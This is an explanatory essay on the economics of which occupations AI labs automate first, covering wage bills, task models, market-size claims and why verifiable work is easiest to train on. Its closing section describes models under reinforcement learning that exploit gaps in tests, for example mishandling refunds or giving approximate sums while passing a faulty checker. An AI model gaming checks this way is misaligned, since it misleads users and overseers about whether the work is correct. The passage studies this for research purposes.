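# Which kinds of work frontier AI labs are economically pushed to automate first

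## Tasks, occupations and who decides what is automated

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer customers and draft documents, and the labs earn money when somebody pays for that work. Labs put more effort into some kinds of work than others. Some work sells for more, and models learn some kinds far more easily, so AI reaches some occupations well before others. Economists studied an older version of this problem for looms, computers and industrial robots, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

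### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as fixing a software error or answering a billing question, and almost every job contains many of them. *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson, gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and documents findings. A machine that read X-rays perfectly would take over only one of these tasks. Automation means handing a task entirely to a machine, while augmentation means that a person and a machine do it together.

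The standard list of tasks for the United States is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It covers 1,016 occupational titles, with detailed data on 923 of them. The current release, dated August 2026 on O*NET's *What's New?* page, uses ratings from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts. According to its documentation, O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is classed as "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

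O*NET's page for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, for example, lists 28 tasks. They include reconciling bank records, matching order forms with invoices, processing payroll, preparing tax forms, answering the telephone and taking deposits to the bank. The list also includes operating 10-key calculators and typewriters, which suggests that the descriptions are some years out of date. This single list covers about 1.6 million people in firms of every size.

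O*NET also sorts its task statements into some 2,000 broader "detailed work activities" that cut across occupations. A company whose model reconciles financial records well, for example, can sell that ability for use in many jobs besides bookkeeping. Researchers use the database to calculate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

### The cost rule

Knowing the tasks does not settle which of them a machine will take over. The usual answer comes from the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of that literature, sets it out compactly. Producing anything requires completing a set of tasks, and a firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine completes it at the lowest cost. In slightly simplified notation, automating a task pays when

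$$\frac{w}{\psi_L} > \frac{1}{\psi_K \, q}$$

The left side is the cost of one unit of output from a worker, where $w$ is the wage and $\psi_L$ is how much of the task the worker completes in the time that wage pays for. The right side is the cost of one unit of output from machinery or software, where $1/q$ is the price of a unit of machinery or software and $\psi_K$ is how much of the task that unit performs. A high wage alone therefore doesn't make a task worth automating, because a fast, well-paid worker can still cost little per unit of output.

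Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour matches 12 invoices an hour, or $2.50 per invoice. Software would replace the clerk at this task whether it cost $2.40 per invoice or five cents. The clerk loses the same work in both cases, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect. But the saving, which is the source of the productivity effect, is 4% in the first case and 98% in the second. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. These are the worst kind for workers, because they displace people without making the economy much richer.

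Restrepo's model makes two simplifications that matter a good deal for AI. One is that a machine is a perfect substitute for the worker within a narrow task, as a welding robot is for a welder. He notes that economists can relax this assumption, for example where customers would rather deal with a human. The problem is more general with AI because its output can look finished and be wrong, so an employer who cannot trust its quality has to pay someone to check it.

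The other simplification is that new technology comes from outside the model. In the basic model, $q$ starts at zero for some tasks, meaning that no machine can do them at any price, and then a new technology makes $q$ positive. Restrepo mentions extensions in which the technology comes from firms' own research spending. These extensions matter for AI because labs decide which tasks to work on, and the cost rule applies only after they have decided.

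### From written rules to learned examples

For most of the computer era, engineers had little freedom to choose which tasks to automate. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) begins with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Modern computers were far cheaper and faster, but somebody still had to spell out every step in advance. The paper therefore calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators fitted this definition, but driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque did not. Most adults can do both without being able to explain how, a difficulty the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

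To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998 with job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved, on a percentile scale with the 1960 average set at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points, after rising in the 1960s, while the average for non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, rose by 11.5. Industries that had relied most on routine work in 1960 later adopted computers faster. This relationship is robust, but an industry's share of routine work accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how far it had computerised by 1997.

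The same paper mentions neural networks, the systems that now matter, in a footnote as software under development that had played little role so far. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Autor and Thompson judge that modern AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", since it learns the unwritten part of a skill from data. They add that in almost all cases the machine cannot explain to people what it has learned, so the paradox now applies to computers as well as people. This matters for oversight.

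So automation is largely no longer limited to tasks whose procedure somebody can write down. But a model still needs good examples, or many attempts that can be scored reliably, and these cost much less to obtain for some kinds of work than for others.

### Why an automated task is not a lost job

An occupation may not disappear even if AI can do most of its tasks. The best-known evidence for this is a comparison of two clerical jobs in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025). In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work, and computers then took over much of it in both occupations. By 2018, the two occupations had moved in opposite directions.

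| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

(O*NET's figure of 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks in 2024 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while Autor and Thompson work from census data, so the two do not show a recovery since 2018.)

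Automation raised pay for accounting clerks and lowered it for inventory clerks because it left them with different kinds of tasks. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving the harder work of tracing discrepancies and solving problems. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, the part of the job that had needed training, and left counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, so pay fell.

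The argument assumes that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks, because splitting them up is awkward. It also assumes that a more expert worker can always do a less expert worker's tasks, but not the reverse. If both hold, removing a task changes who qualifies for the job as well as how much work there is.

Two occupations are weak evidence on their own. The growth of online retail must have created many stockroom jobs whatever the scanners did, and Autor and Thompson concede that another plausible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks is that more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. Their wider analysis is stronger evidence. They compared the task lists of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, and measured the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When the tasks an occupation lost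 were simple by its standards, wages tended to rise and employment to fall, and when they were its expert tasks, the reverse happened. Occupations that lost more tasks than they gained also tended to shrink.

The same tool can take over minor tasks for some workers in an occupation and the most valuable part of the job for others. In software, Autor and Thompson expect AI to relieve senior engineers of boilerplate code and routine debugging, which were never what made them valuable. Junior engineers, however, were valued for writing basic working code.

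### Who makes the choice

Three parties decide what AI automates, and they decide different things.

Labs choose where to put training effort and which products to release. Their stated aims are broad. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The tasks a lab chooses to measure are better evidence of its priorities. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that OpenAI's economists built its GDPval test by taking 44 of the occupations that contribute most to US output, identifying the tasks that consumed the most time, and turning these into 1,320 test items. This doesn't establish what OpenAI trains its models to do, but it does show that the company considers where the economic value is.

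Firms that build on the labs' models decide what their tools are for. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI products for aircraft mechanics, a certified trade with median pay of $79,000. The "Automator" directs an untrained person with a screwdriver and a head-mounted camera. The "Assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who decides. "Liftoff" teaches mechanics to work on spacecraft. One underlying model could plausibly support all three, but the Automator would push mechanics' pay down, while Liftoff would open up new work. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in creating new tasks for people. One reason they give for caution about that preference is that a tool that replaces an expert has to be nearly flawless, whereas a tool that helps one can be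 useful despite many faults.

Employers decide what to buy and how much of the work to hand over, and they may automate much less than is technically possible. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, compares their expectations with official German estimates, which rate tax clerks as 100% substitutable because software can do practically every core task listed for the job. The study adds that actual adoption depends on regulation, demand and reorganising the firm. When employers do adopt AI, much of the effort goes into doing existing tasks faster, cheaper or with fewer people, according to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school.

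The roles overlap because labs sell finished products as well as access to their models, and are also employers with a good deal of research and programming to automate.

### What "first" can mean

Claims about what AI will automate first often run together three events that can lie years apart.

*First capability* is the point at which a model can do a task to a professional standard. AI has improved quickly on this measure. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83% of the time on a set of 220 GDPval tasks.

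*First large product* is the point at which many customers pay for AI to do the work. Reliability, price and law can delay this even after AI can do the work. Tawil notes that self-driving cars took more than two decades to become reliable.

*First effect on employment* is the point at which hiring, pay or the number of jobs changes. It can be hard to see because a company can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, as Thompson points out in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Stanford researchers found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, in a November 2025 preprint that Tawil cites. Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected the labour market so far.

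An occupation can be early on one of these measures and late on another. If the official estimates are right, German tax clerks rank among the earliest on capability, but that doesn't establish when their employers will automate the work. The labs' incentives most directly affect capability and products. Employment depends on much that no lab controls, including which tasks remain after automation, as it did for the two kinds of clerk.

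The order in which work is automated matters for safety as well as wages, because people and institutions can oversee some work much better than other work. If labs and their customers begin with work that is valuable and easy to check, will the same incentives later push them to automate work where customers, regulators or courts would find mistakes hard to detect?

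## How wages set the value of automating a kind of work

A lab deciding where to put its training effort can start from a rough estimate of what success would earn. Employers already pay people to do the work, and few would pay more for a machine that did the same thing. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$V = N \times w \times a \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers in an occupation and $w$ is their average yearly pay. Their product is the wage bill, the total pay of everyone who does that kind of work. $a$ is the share of working time that AI can take over, and $s$ is the share of the saved pay that goes to the sellers of AI, with customers keeping the rest. $V$ is a year's revenue for all sellers together, before they pay for computing.

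### Four occupations compared

The job and pay figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the official US survey of employers, and describe May 2025. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Occupation | Jobs | Mean yearly pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3,379,720 | $101,420 | $343 billion |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion |
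| Lawyers | 754,500 | $185,840 | $140 billion |
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | $46,590 | $121 billion |

A lawyer earns nearly twice as much as a nurse, but there are more than four times as many nurses, so the wage bill for nurses is much larger. The totals are approximate. The Bureau converts hourly pay to yearly pay by assuming 2,080 hours of work, so the totals count part-time workers as full-time. The survey also leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, which matters most for lawyers, since partners are often the best paid at a law firm. It also excludes benefits, so employers spend more on all four occupations than the table shows.

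The other two numbers, the share of working time that AI takes over and the share of the saved pay that sellers keep, are far less certain. The next table shows how much the ranking depends on the values assumed for them. Each cell lists the two percentages in that order.

| Occupation | Same assumptions for all | AI takes over more desk work | Competition also differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $20.6bn (30%, 20%) | $6.9bn (10%, 20%) | $6.9bn (10%, 20%) |
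| Software developers | $15.0bn (30%, 20%) | $20.0bn (40%, 20%) | $10.0bn (40%, 10%) |
| Lawyers | $8.4bn (30%, 20%) | $8.4bn (30%, 20%) | $12.6bn (30%, 30%) |
| Customer service representatives | $7.3bn (30%, 20%) | $14.5bn (60%, 20%) | $3.6bn (60%, 5%) |

AI is unlikely to be able to do the same share of every job. If it could, the ranking would follow the wage bill, and nursing would come first. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered nurses*, employers routinely allowed telework for only 1.1% of nurses in 2025, and 79.4% of nurses had to talk with patients or other outsiders every few minutes. Both figures suggest that a model without a body could not do most of the job, although neither measures what AI can do.

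Software development comes first when the share is lower for nurses and higher for customer service. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which many companies sell good coding and support tools, which drives down the prices of those tools, while few sell legal tools that law firms trust. Lawyers then come first, although AI does no more of their work than before.

Software developers rank first or second in every column. This is partly due to the chosen percentages, but they would have to be quite different to push developers far down the list. If sellers kept the same share in every occupation, automating 40% of developers' time would be worth as much as automating about 71% of lawyers' time, 83% of customer service representatives' time, or 29% of nurses' time.

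The formula wrongly assumes that employers can turn any saved time into money. A call centre that needs 30% fewer hours can leave vacancies unfilled, but a hospital that saves each nurse five minutes per patient on notes still needs somebody on the ward. The nurse may do better work or go home on time, but neither reduces the hospital's costs.

Using today's wage bill to estimate the market also assumes that the amount of work is fixed. If AI makes software cheaper, firms may order more of it, including software they would never have paid a developer to write. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 10% growth in developer jobs from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations, partly because of demand for AI products. The Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives*, in an older projection, forecasts a 5% fall in that occupation's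 jobs from 2022 to 2032. So today's wage bill probably underestimates the market in software, and is probably a worse guide there than in customer service.

### Why high pay is not enough

Paediatric surgeons have the highest average pay of any occupation in the Bureau's survey, at $502,050. Even if a model could do much of their work, they would be a poor first target for a lab because the survey counts only 1,190 of them, and their combined wages are about $600 million. Customer service representatives each earn less than a tenth as much, but their combined wages are about 200 times larger.

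The size of the wage bill matters because training is a fixed cost. A lab pays for the data, experts and computing once, however many people use the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model to do either occupation's work well costs $200 million, that AI takes over 10% of the working time, and that one lab collects 20% of the wages saved. Surgeons' work would bring in about $12 million a year, so the lab would need almost 17 years to recover its money. Customer service work would bring in $2.4 billion a year and repay the cost in about a month.

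A lab can also spread the cost of training across occupations, since many jobs contain similar tasks. This makes some poorly paid work more attractive to automate than it looks. Office and administrative support jobs in the United States pay $51,560 on average, well below the national mean of $69,770, but there are 17.8 million of them, with a combined wage bill of about $915 billion. Computer and mathematical jobs pay more than twice as much on average, but their combined wage bill is about $632 billion. But the office category includes work as different as sorting mail and processing insurance claims, so no single round of training would cover all of it.

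High wages matter most when AI needs a lot of computing to do the work. Developers earn $71.20 an hour on average and customer service representatives $22.40. If the computing needed to replace an hour of either worker's time costs $2, both leave plenty of room for profit. If it costs $20, the gap is still $51.20 for the developer but only $2.40 for the representative, and a buyer who also has to check the output may find no saving left. A lab can therefore afford to run a model much longer on a software problem than on a billing question.

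How much of that gap a lab can keep depends on its rivals. If the clerk matches invoices at $2.50 each and software can do it for five cents, a company with the only good model could charge $2.40 and employers would still save money. Once a second company has an equally good model, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and the price moves towards five cents. The work is as valuable as before, but employers now get nearly all of the saving.

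If the price only covers the running cost, a lab can't recover the cost of training. Labs therefore have reason to prefer work where a slightly better model is worth much more to the customer, or where rivals are some way behind. Work that a cheap model already does well enough is less attractive, however many people do it. The small share for customer service sellers in the last column of the table represents this kind of market.

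### Restrepo's cap on pay

Competition also changes what the workers themselves can earn, and so the wage that went into the estimate. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this leads if AI can eventually do every kind of work. He assumes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into any useful work. His conclusion is that the computing cost of replicating a person's work then sets an upper limit on that person's pay:

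$$\text{pay per hour} \le A \times \alpha$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the amount of computing needed to do what the person does in an hour, and $A$ is the value of what one unit of computing could produce elsewhere. For people who can do several tasks, $\alpha$ comes from the task that needs the most computing, because doing that task saves the most computing.

Suppose AI needs 400 units of computing to do an hour of contract drafting, and each unit is worth 10 cents. The computing then costs $40. No firm would pay a lawyer $89.35 an hour, the current US average, for work it could get for $40. But pay wouldn't fall to zero. If lawyers offered to draft for $30 an hour, firms would hire them and use the computing for something else, which would push the wage back up towards $40. Workers whose tasks AI can do are still useful because their work frees computing power for other uses.

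The cap also applies to people whose work nobody automates, because if they earned more than $A \times \alpha$, somebody would automate it. Restrepo expects some work to stay with people because their pay is below this cap. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without expanding. In his model, computers eventually do all bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, while some supplementary work may never be worth the computing it would require.

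His examples of supplementary work, which he describes as only illustrative, include customer support and judicial work. Customer support is a surprising choice, given how many companies already sell AI for it. That example in particular seems to fit present costs poorly, because answering a billing question takes little computing and an employer can save money by automating it now. It would make sense only if the computing had much better uses, or if support workers' pay fell a long way.

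In the model, the order of automation depends on whether computing or methods for automating tasks are scarce. If AI can do the work but computing is scarce, each group of workers loses its tasks gradually, beginning with those that need the least computing. If computing is plentiful but methods are lacking, firms automate each task as soon as somebody finds out how, and wages can fall suddenly. In the meantime, workers whose tasks AI still can't do may earn a large premium, because the automated work around them has become cheaper and more plentiful. That premium increases the reward for automating their tasks, so the hard part of an occupation may become more valuable to automate a few years after a lab starts on the easy part.

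In the value formula, $w$ is the wage before automation. In the drafting example, a lab that multiplied lawyers' current pay by the hours it hoped to replace would overestimate the long-run market by more than half, even if it had no competitors, because firms would value each of those hours at $40. In Restrepo's model, that $40 goes to whoever owns the computing power. The model has no separate payment for whoever invented the AI, so it can't explain how a lab recovers its training costs.

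The argument is about the long run and makes strong assumptions: markets are competitive, computing power grows without limit, and machines with enough computing power can make up for any shortcoming, including the lack of a human touch. It also leaves out the cost of checking the quality of the machines' work. Restrepo discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

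### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a far larger estimate based on the value of labour. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, was likely to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. Companies going public usually publish such a figure, called a "total addressable market". It is the yearly revenue they would have if they captured every possible sale, not a forecast.

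Anthropic reached its $30 trillion market estimate by considering all the work that AI models could complete, according to Dina (2026) in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. It counted the value of human labour, whereas a software company would normally count spending on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, defended the approach to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*, saying that if a product replaces human work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

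The Bureau's survey provides a rough check on the $30 trillion estimate. It counts 155.5 million US jobs that pay $69,770 on average, or about $10.8 trillion in total. If AI did all of that work and its sellers charged as much as the workers were paid, they would collect a little over a third of the estimate. The estimate must therefore include workers in other countries, value beyond wages, or both. If sellers did charge that much, their customers would save nothing and have little reason to switch to AI.

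Analysts had similar doubts. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd, pointing out that the US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Brunicki expected professional investors to treat the number as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and products. He also thought companies might turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems, which would limit Anthropic's share of the market. Nolan mentions a reported ambition of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, less than 1% of $30 trillion.

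The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, gives no market size, so the number should still be treated as the *Journal*'s reporting from August. Anthropic's actual revenue was far smaller, at $16.3 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

The $30 trillion figure is more useful as a sign that a lab thinks the prospect of being paid for work that people now do will persuade investors. They can reasonably ignore it as a prediction.

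### Can anyone choose the direction?

An estimate based on wages leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagined a tool that taught aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft. It would score close to zero on the formula because hardly anybody is paid to do that work today, while a tool that let an untrained person replace the mechanic would score well. So a lab or investor who relies on the formula will tend to favour replacing people, even if tools that teach people new work would eventually be worth more.

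Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made a broader version of this argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this goal has had too much influence. Researchers measure progress by how well machines match people, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to design a new one, and the US taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. The "trap" is that workers who become replaceable lose bargaining power, and with it their ability to change the arrangement. He thinks these incentives produce too much automation and too little augmentation, though he does not oppose automation as such. Daron Acemoglu has made similar arguments for years, and favours changes to taxes and research funding.

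Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, think people have limited control over which technologies get developed. In their essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that inventions arrive once the earlier ones they depend on exist. They note that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same technologies. They think AI that assists people may come first, but that full automation is inevitable because systems that need no human help will eventually be cheaper, and firms or countries that refuse them will lose to those that don't.

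Suppose a tax change made the clerk in the invoice example 10% cheaper to employ, so that each invoice cost $2.25 rather than $2.50. The employer would keep the clerk if the software cost $2.40 per invoice, but would still switch if it cost five cents. Tax changes can therefore prevent automation that barely saves money, which is the "so-so" kind that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider worst for workers. They can do very little once AI is far cheaper than a person. If computing costs keep falling, that will be true of more and more work, which makes it harder to argue that better incentives would be enough.

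Research funding might have a larger effect, since it acts before the prices are known. But to show that labs are neglecting augmentation, Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu would need examples of tools that nobody built but that would have been just as profitable. The three products for mechanics are imaginary, so they illustrate the choice but don't show that companies get it wrong.

Mechanize's historical evidence is also weak on timing. Several people invented the telephone at about the same time, which suggests that somebody was going to invent it. But this is little help in judging whether one kind of work had to be automated ten years before another, and ten years is a long time for the people who do that work. Working technologies also don't always spread. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and many countries ban reproductive cloning. But neither technology offered savings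 in almost every industry, so they are weak precedents for holding back AI.

Restrepo's model doesn't fully match either side's view. He assumes, as the Mechanize founders expect, that AI will be able to do everything, but he still finds that people may keep some work because computing power is worth more when used for other work. He also takes technical progress as given, so his model can't show whether different incentives would have led to different inventions.

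Both sides also have a stake in how people think about this. Mechanize sells training environments, and its founders have described the world's wages as their market, so it suits their business if people believe full automation is inevitable. That doesn't make them wrong, but their own work is some evidence against the idea that nobody is choosing, because a company that decides which simulated workplaces to build has some influence over which tasks models learn first.

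As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Its directors could accept lower profits and decline to sell a product that replaced a whole occupation. But if a rival had a model that was nearly as good, employers could buy from the rival, and the workers would be no better off.

On balance, the founders of Mechanize are more convincing than Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu about work that AI can do at a small fraction of the wage, but less convincing about the order and pace of automation. Neither argument explains why models learned to fix software errors long before they could do much of a nurse's job. Wages don't explain it either, since nurses have a larger total wage bill than software developers.

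## Why work that a computer can check is easiest to train on

A computer can often check within seconds whether a developer's repair to a program works, which sets the job apart from a nurse's in a way that wages don't capture. Labs use such checks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The checker, which scores the attempts, can be a program, another model or a person, and a program is by far the cheapest.

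### One software error, eight attempts

Suppose an invoicing program charges some customers sales tax twice. A lab can turn this fault into a training task by giving a model the code, a description of the problem and tools for editing files. The lab also needs tests that run the program on sample invoices and compare each total with the correct one. The model then tries the repair eight times. Its attempts differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

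The next step is to compare the eight scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain how a widely used method called GRPO does this. It gives each attempt a value:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores differ. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The training software then changes the model's internal settings slightly to make the text of the two successes more likely and that of the six failures less likely. The lab repeats this over thousands of tasks.

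Nobody has to explain the repair to the model, but a single score doesn't show which steps helped. Every part of a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any pointless edits, so it takes many attempts to separate the useful steps from the rest.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model has no success to move towards. If all eight pass, it has no failure to move away from. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the adjustment is $\sigma$ multiplied by the contrast between the successful and the failed attempts. For $k$ successes among $G$ attempts,

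$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight attempts scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all or none do. An experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 tries. These problems gave the model nothing to learn from, and the rest of each adjustment mostly kept it close to its starting version.

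Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would teach nothing on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training method that throws these groups away and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones, but the extra attempts cost computing. If a model gets a task right with probability $p$, it needs on average

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

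attempts to produce at least one success and one failure, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is three attempts when the model succeeds half the time, 50 when it succeeds 2% of the time, and about 1,000 when it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

A computer can check 50 attempts at the invoice task for almost nothing by running the tests on each one. If the task were to draft a contract clause, and a lawyer on the average US pay of $89.35 an hour took ten minutes to mark each attempt, checking 50 attempts would cost about $745. A training run needs thousands of tasks. Labs can reduce the cost with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts write once and a model applies many times, but the software task doesn't need them.

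### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that checking a task can take much more or much less effort than doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. People can make checking easier by preparing in advance, as a teacher does by writing an answer key and a software team does by writing tests.

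Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to the tax repair and to drafting a contract.

| Condition | Repairing the invoice program | Drafting a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes, if the tax rules are clear | Lawyers disagree about wording and about acceptable risk |
| Speed: checking takes seconds | Yes | Reading takes minutes or hours, and a dispute may come years later |
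| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes, on as many computers as the lab has | Only with as many lawyers |
| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | Depends on how thorough the tests are | Two reviewers may mark the same clause differently |
| Graded reward: attempts can be ranked | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Partly, by a reviewer's opinion |

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise only in a setting that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Resetting isn't on Wei's list, but it helps explain why nursing is harder to train on than programming. A lab can restore a broken program to its original state in a second, but it can't do that with a patient.

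Wei and Karpathy both base forecasts on their conditions. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the task can be verified, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Karpathy thinks the best predictor of which jobs computers would change in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the procedure, which is close to what Autor, Levy and Murnane meant by "routine" work. For AI, he thinks the best predictor is whether the result can be verified. He expects AI to improve fastest at verifiable tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and more slowly at creative work, strategic work and work that depends on context.

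Wei's version is bolder and harder to test. If an easily checked task stays unsolved, a defender of the law can always say it wasn't solvable. His main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

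Easy checking also doesn't help train a model that never succeeds. Anybody can check the proposed factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but a model that guessed would practically never be right, and it would learn nothing from attempts that all failed. One way to address this is a graded reward, which gives credit for partial success. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models released over about three years each tried to reproduce the same AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail standard, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence, since it covers one task with three attempts per model, but it suggests that some work looks impossible to check only because no attempt is yet good enough to be worth scoring.

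### When the checker passes wrong answers

Real tests miss some errors. Suppose the tests for the invoice program accept every correct repair but also 5% of wrong ones. The damage depends heavily on how often the model is right.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | 20% are right | 2% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempts, all rewarded | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong attempts | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong attempts rewarded | 40 | 49 |
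| Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong | 17% | 71% |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns. But when right attempts are rare, they can be outnumbered by wrong ones that the checker accepts, even if it accepts only a small fraction of the wrong ones. With this checker, that happens once the model is right less than about 4.8% of the time. Labs need better checkers as they move to harder work, and they can't just stay with easier tasks, because a model learns very little from tasks it nearly always gets right.

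What the model learns from the 49 bad rewards depends on whether the mistakes have anything in common. If the checker errs at random, each kind of wrong repair still fails 95% of the time. Training then pushes right repairs up and wrong ones down on average, even though most of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that random errors shrink the learning signal by a factor

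$$J = 1 - \text{(share of wrong answers accepted)} - \text{(share of right answers rejected)}$$

which is 0.95 here, so the model would learn only slightly more slowly. Models can tolerate far worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a set of maths problems, compared with 76% when the scores were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the tolerance varies.

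Gaps in tests are rarely random, though. If none of the sample invoices includes a refund, a repair that mishandles refunds but gets everything else right will always pass. Suppose all 49 faulty repairs that passed were of this kind. The training software gives them the same score as the 20 correct repairs, so it makes both more likely. If both became more common at the same rate, the model would eventually mishandle refunds in about 71% of its repairs while passing every test. At that point all eight attempts would score 1 and learning would stop.

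Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. A checker that rejected right answers in one particular format had a similar effect, since the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and training stalled.

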